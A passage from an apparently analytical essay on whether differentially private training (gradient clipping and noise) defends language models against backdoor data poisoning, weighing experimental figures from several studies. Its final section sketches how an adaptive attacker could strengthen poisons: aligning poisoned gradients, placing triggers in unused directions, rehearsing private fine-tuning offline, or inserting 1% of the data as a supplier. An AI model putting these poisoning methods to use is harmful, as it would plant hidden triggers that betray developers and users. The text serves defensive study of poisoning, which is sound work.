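The *AMULET* figures allow a rough estimate of how much smaller the measured influence of a poisoned example is than the privacy guarantee permits. At ε = 1, going from 6 to 673 poisoned examples shifted the attack success rate by about 2.2 standard deviations on the Gaussian scale, or 0.0034 per example. With δ at one in 100,000, the guarantee permits a shift (μ) of about 0.27 per example, 80 times as much. At ε = 8, the measured shift was about 0.0031 per example and the permitted one about 1.7, more than 500 times as much.

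The two measured figures are almost equal, although the guarantee at ε = 8 allows six times as much influence as the guarantee at ε = 1. If the noise provided most of the protection, the attack should have needed far fewer examples at ε = 8. Success rates at 673 examples differed by 4.5 points, about the error in each measurement (4.8 points at ε = 1 and 4.4 at ε = 8). This suggests that clipping provided most of the protection, as Hong and colleagues argued from their small models. A run with the same clipping and no noise would test this directly, if both values of ε used the same clipping threshold.

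Clipping is a plausible explanation because it limits the large gradients that poisoned examples keep late in training. Once a model has learned to judge film reviews, most clean examples have small gradients, but a review whose label contradicts its text keeps a large one because the model still gets it wrong. In ordinary training, those few examples dominate the later updates, and the model learns the trigger because that is the only way to fit them. Clipping caps the size of each example's gradient, so 67 poisoned examples can have no more influence than 67 others at the cap. But 3,367 examples that all move the model in the same direction can still have a large combined effect with clipped gradients.

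If clipping is enough, a developer who worries only about small attacks could clip, leave out the noise and keep more accuracy. In the *AMULET* experiment, private training lowered accuracy by up to 7.6 points at ε = 1 and up to 2.0 points at ε = 8, with little difference in protection between them. But without noise there is no finite ε, so the developer has no proven limit for even one poisoned example. Hong and colleagues' tests with several examples per target show that clipping alone can be weak against a well-designed attack.

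Some of the protection may come from the model learning less. Hong and colleagues' 0% attack success rate came from a network that had lost most of its ability to classify anything, and Xu and colleagues' best results on TREC came from a similarly damaged model. That can't be the whole explanation for the language model at ε = 8, which lost at most two points of accuracy while attack success with 67 poisoned examples fell by 95 points. But test accuracy mostly measures common patterns, so a private model can do well on ordinary reviews and still fail to learn anything that appears in only 67 of 67,349 examples, whether it is a trigger or a piece of slang that reverses the meaning of a sentence. In the GPT-2 experiment with invented facts, private training also missed the rare ones.

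Jagielski and Oprea (2021) raised a related objection in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* which, as Waheed and colleagues summarise it, is that private models can be more susceptible than undefended ones when measured against a non-private model, because privacy and poisoning reduce accuracy on the same records. Comparing a poisoned private model only with a clean private model hides this, since the clean private model already makes those mistakes. The comparison is simpler for backdoors, because the attack success rate under ordinary training can serve as the reference.

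The proof also assumes the worst case, in which the poisoned gradients align perfectly and the attacker sees the parameters after every step. In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) tested how much these assumptions matter by building attackers with different powers. An attacker with all the powers the proof allows reached the proven limit, so the limit for DP-SGD in general cannot be much lower. Attackers with more realistic restrictions fell well short of it. A trigger made of the letters "cf" in film reviews is far from the worst case. The model already handles stray letters in some way, and the poisoned reviews differ in everything but the trigger, so part of each clipped gradient goes towards features unrelated to the attack.

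### An attacker who adapts

Most of these attacks were not designed for private training. The *AMULET* experiment, for example, used the same standard backdoor with and without DP-SGD. An attacker who knows that the developer clips gradients can use poisoned examples that resemble each other, so that their gradients align, or put the trigger in a direction that clean data does not occupy, as Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea did for auditing. The attacker can also add clean examples that help the model single out the trigger, which made some otherwise ineffective poisons work in Clarke and colleagues' experiments. The measured 2.0% is the success rate of one attack, so the best attack with 67 examples must do at least as well.

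An attacker who knows the training recipe can download the base model, collect public film reviews, run the private fine-tuning at home, try hundreds of versions of the poisoned text and submit the one that works best. The group privacy limit already covers text chosen this way, but a laboratory result for one set of examples doesn't limit the damage from a set the attacker has selected for its effect.

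Five training runs are also a small sample. If none of them produces a working backdoor, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The *AMULET* runs at 67 examples varied little, which makes a rate that high unlikely for this attack.

The attacker can also use more examples. In this dataset, 673 examples are 1% of the training set, a small share for someone who works for a company that supplies the data. With that many, half of the triggered reviews received the attacker's label, even at ε = 1. Someone using the same kind of backdoor to get past a spam filter could reword a message that was caught and send it again.
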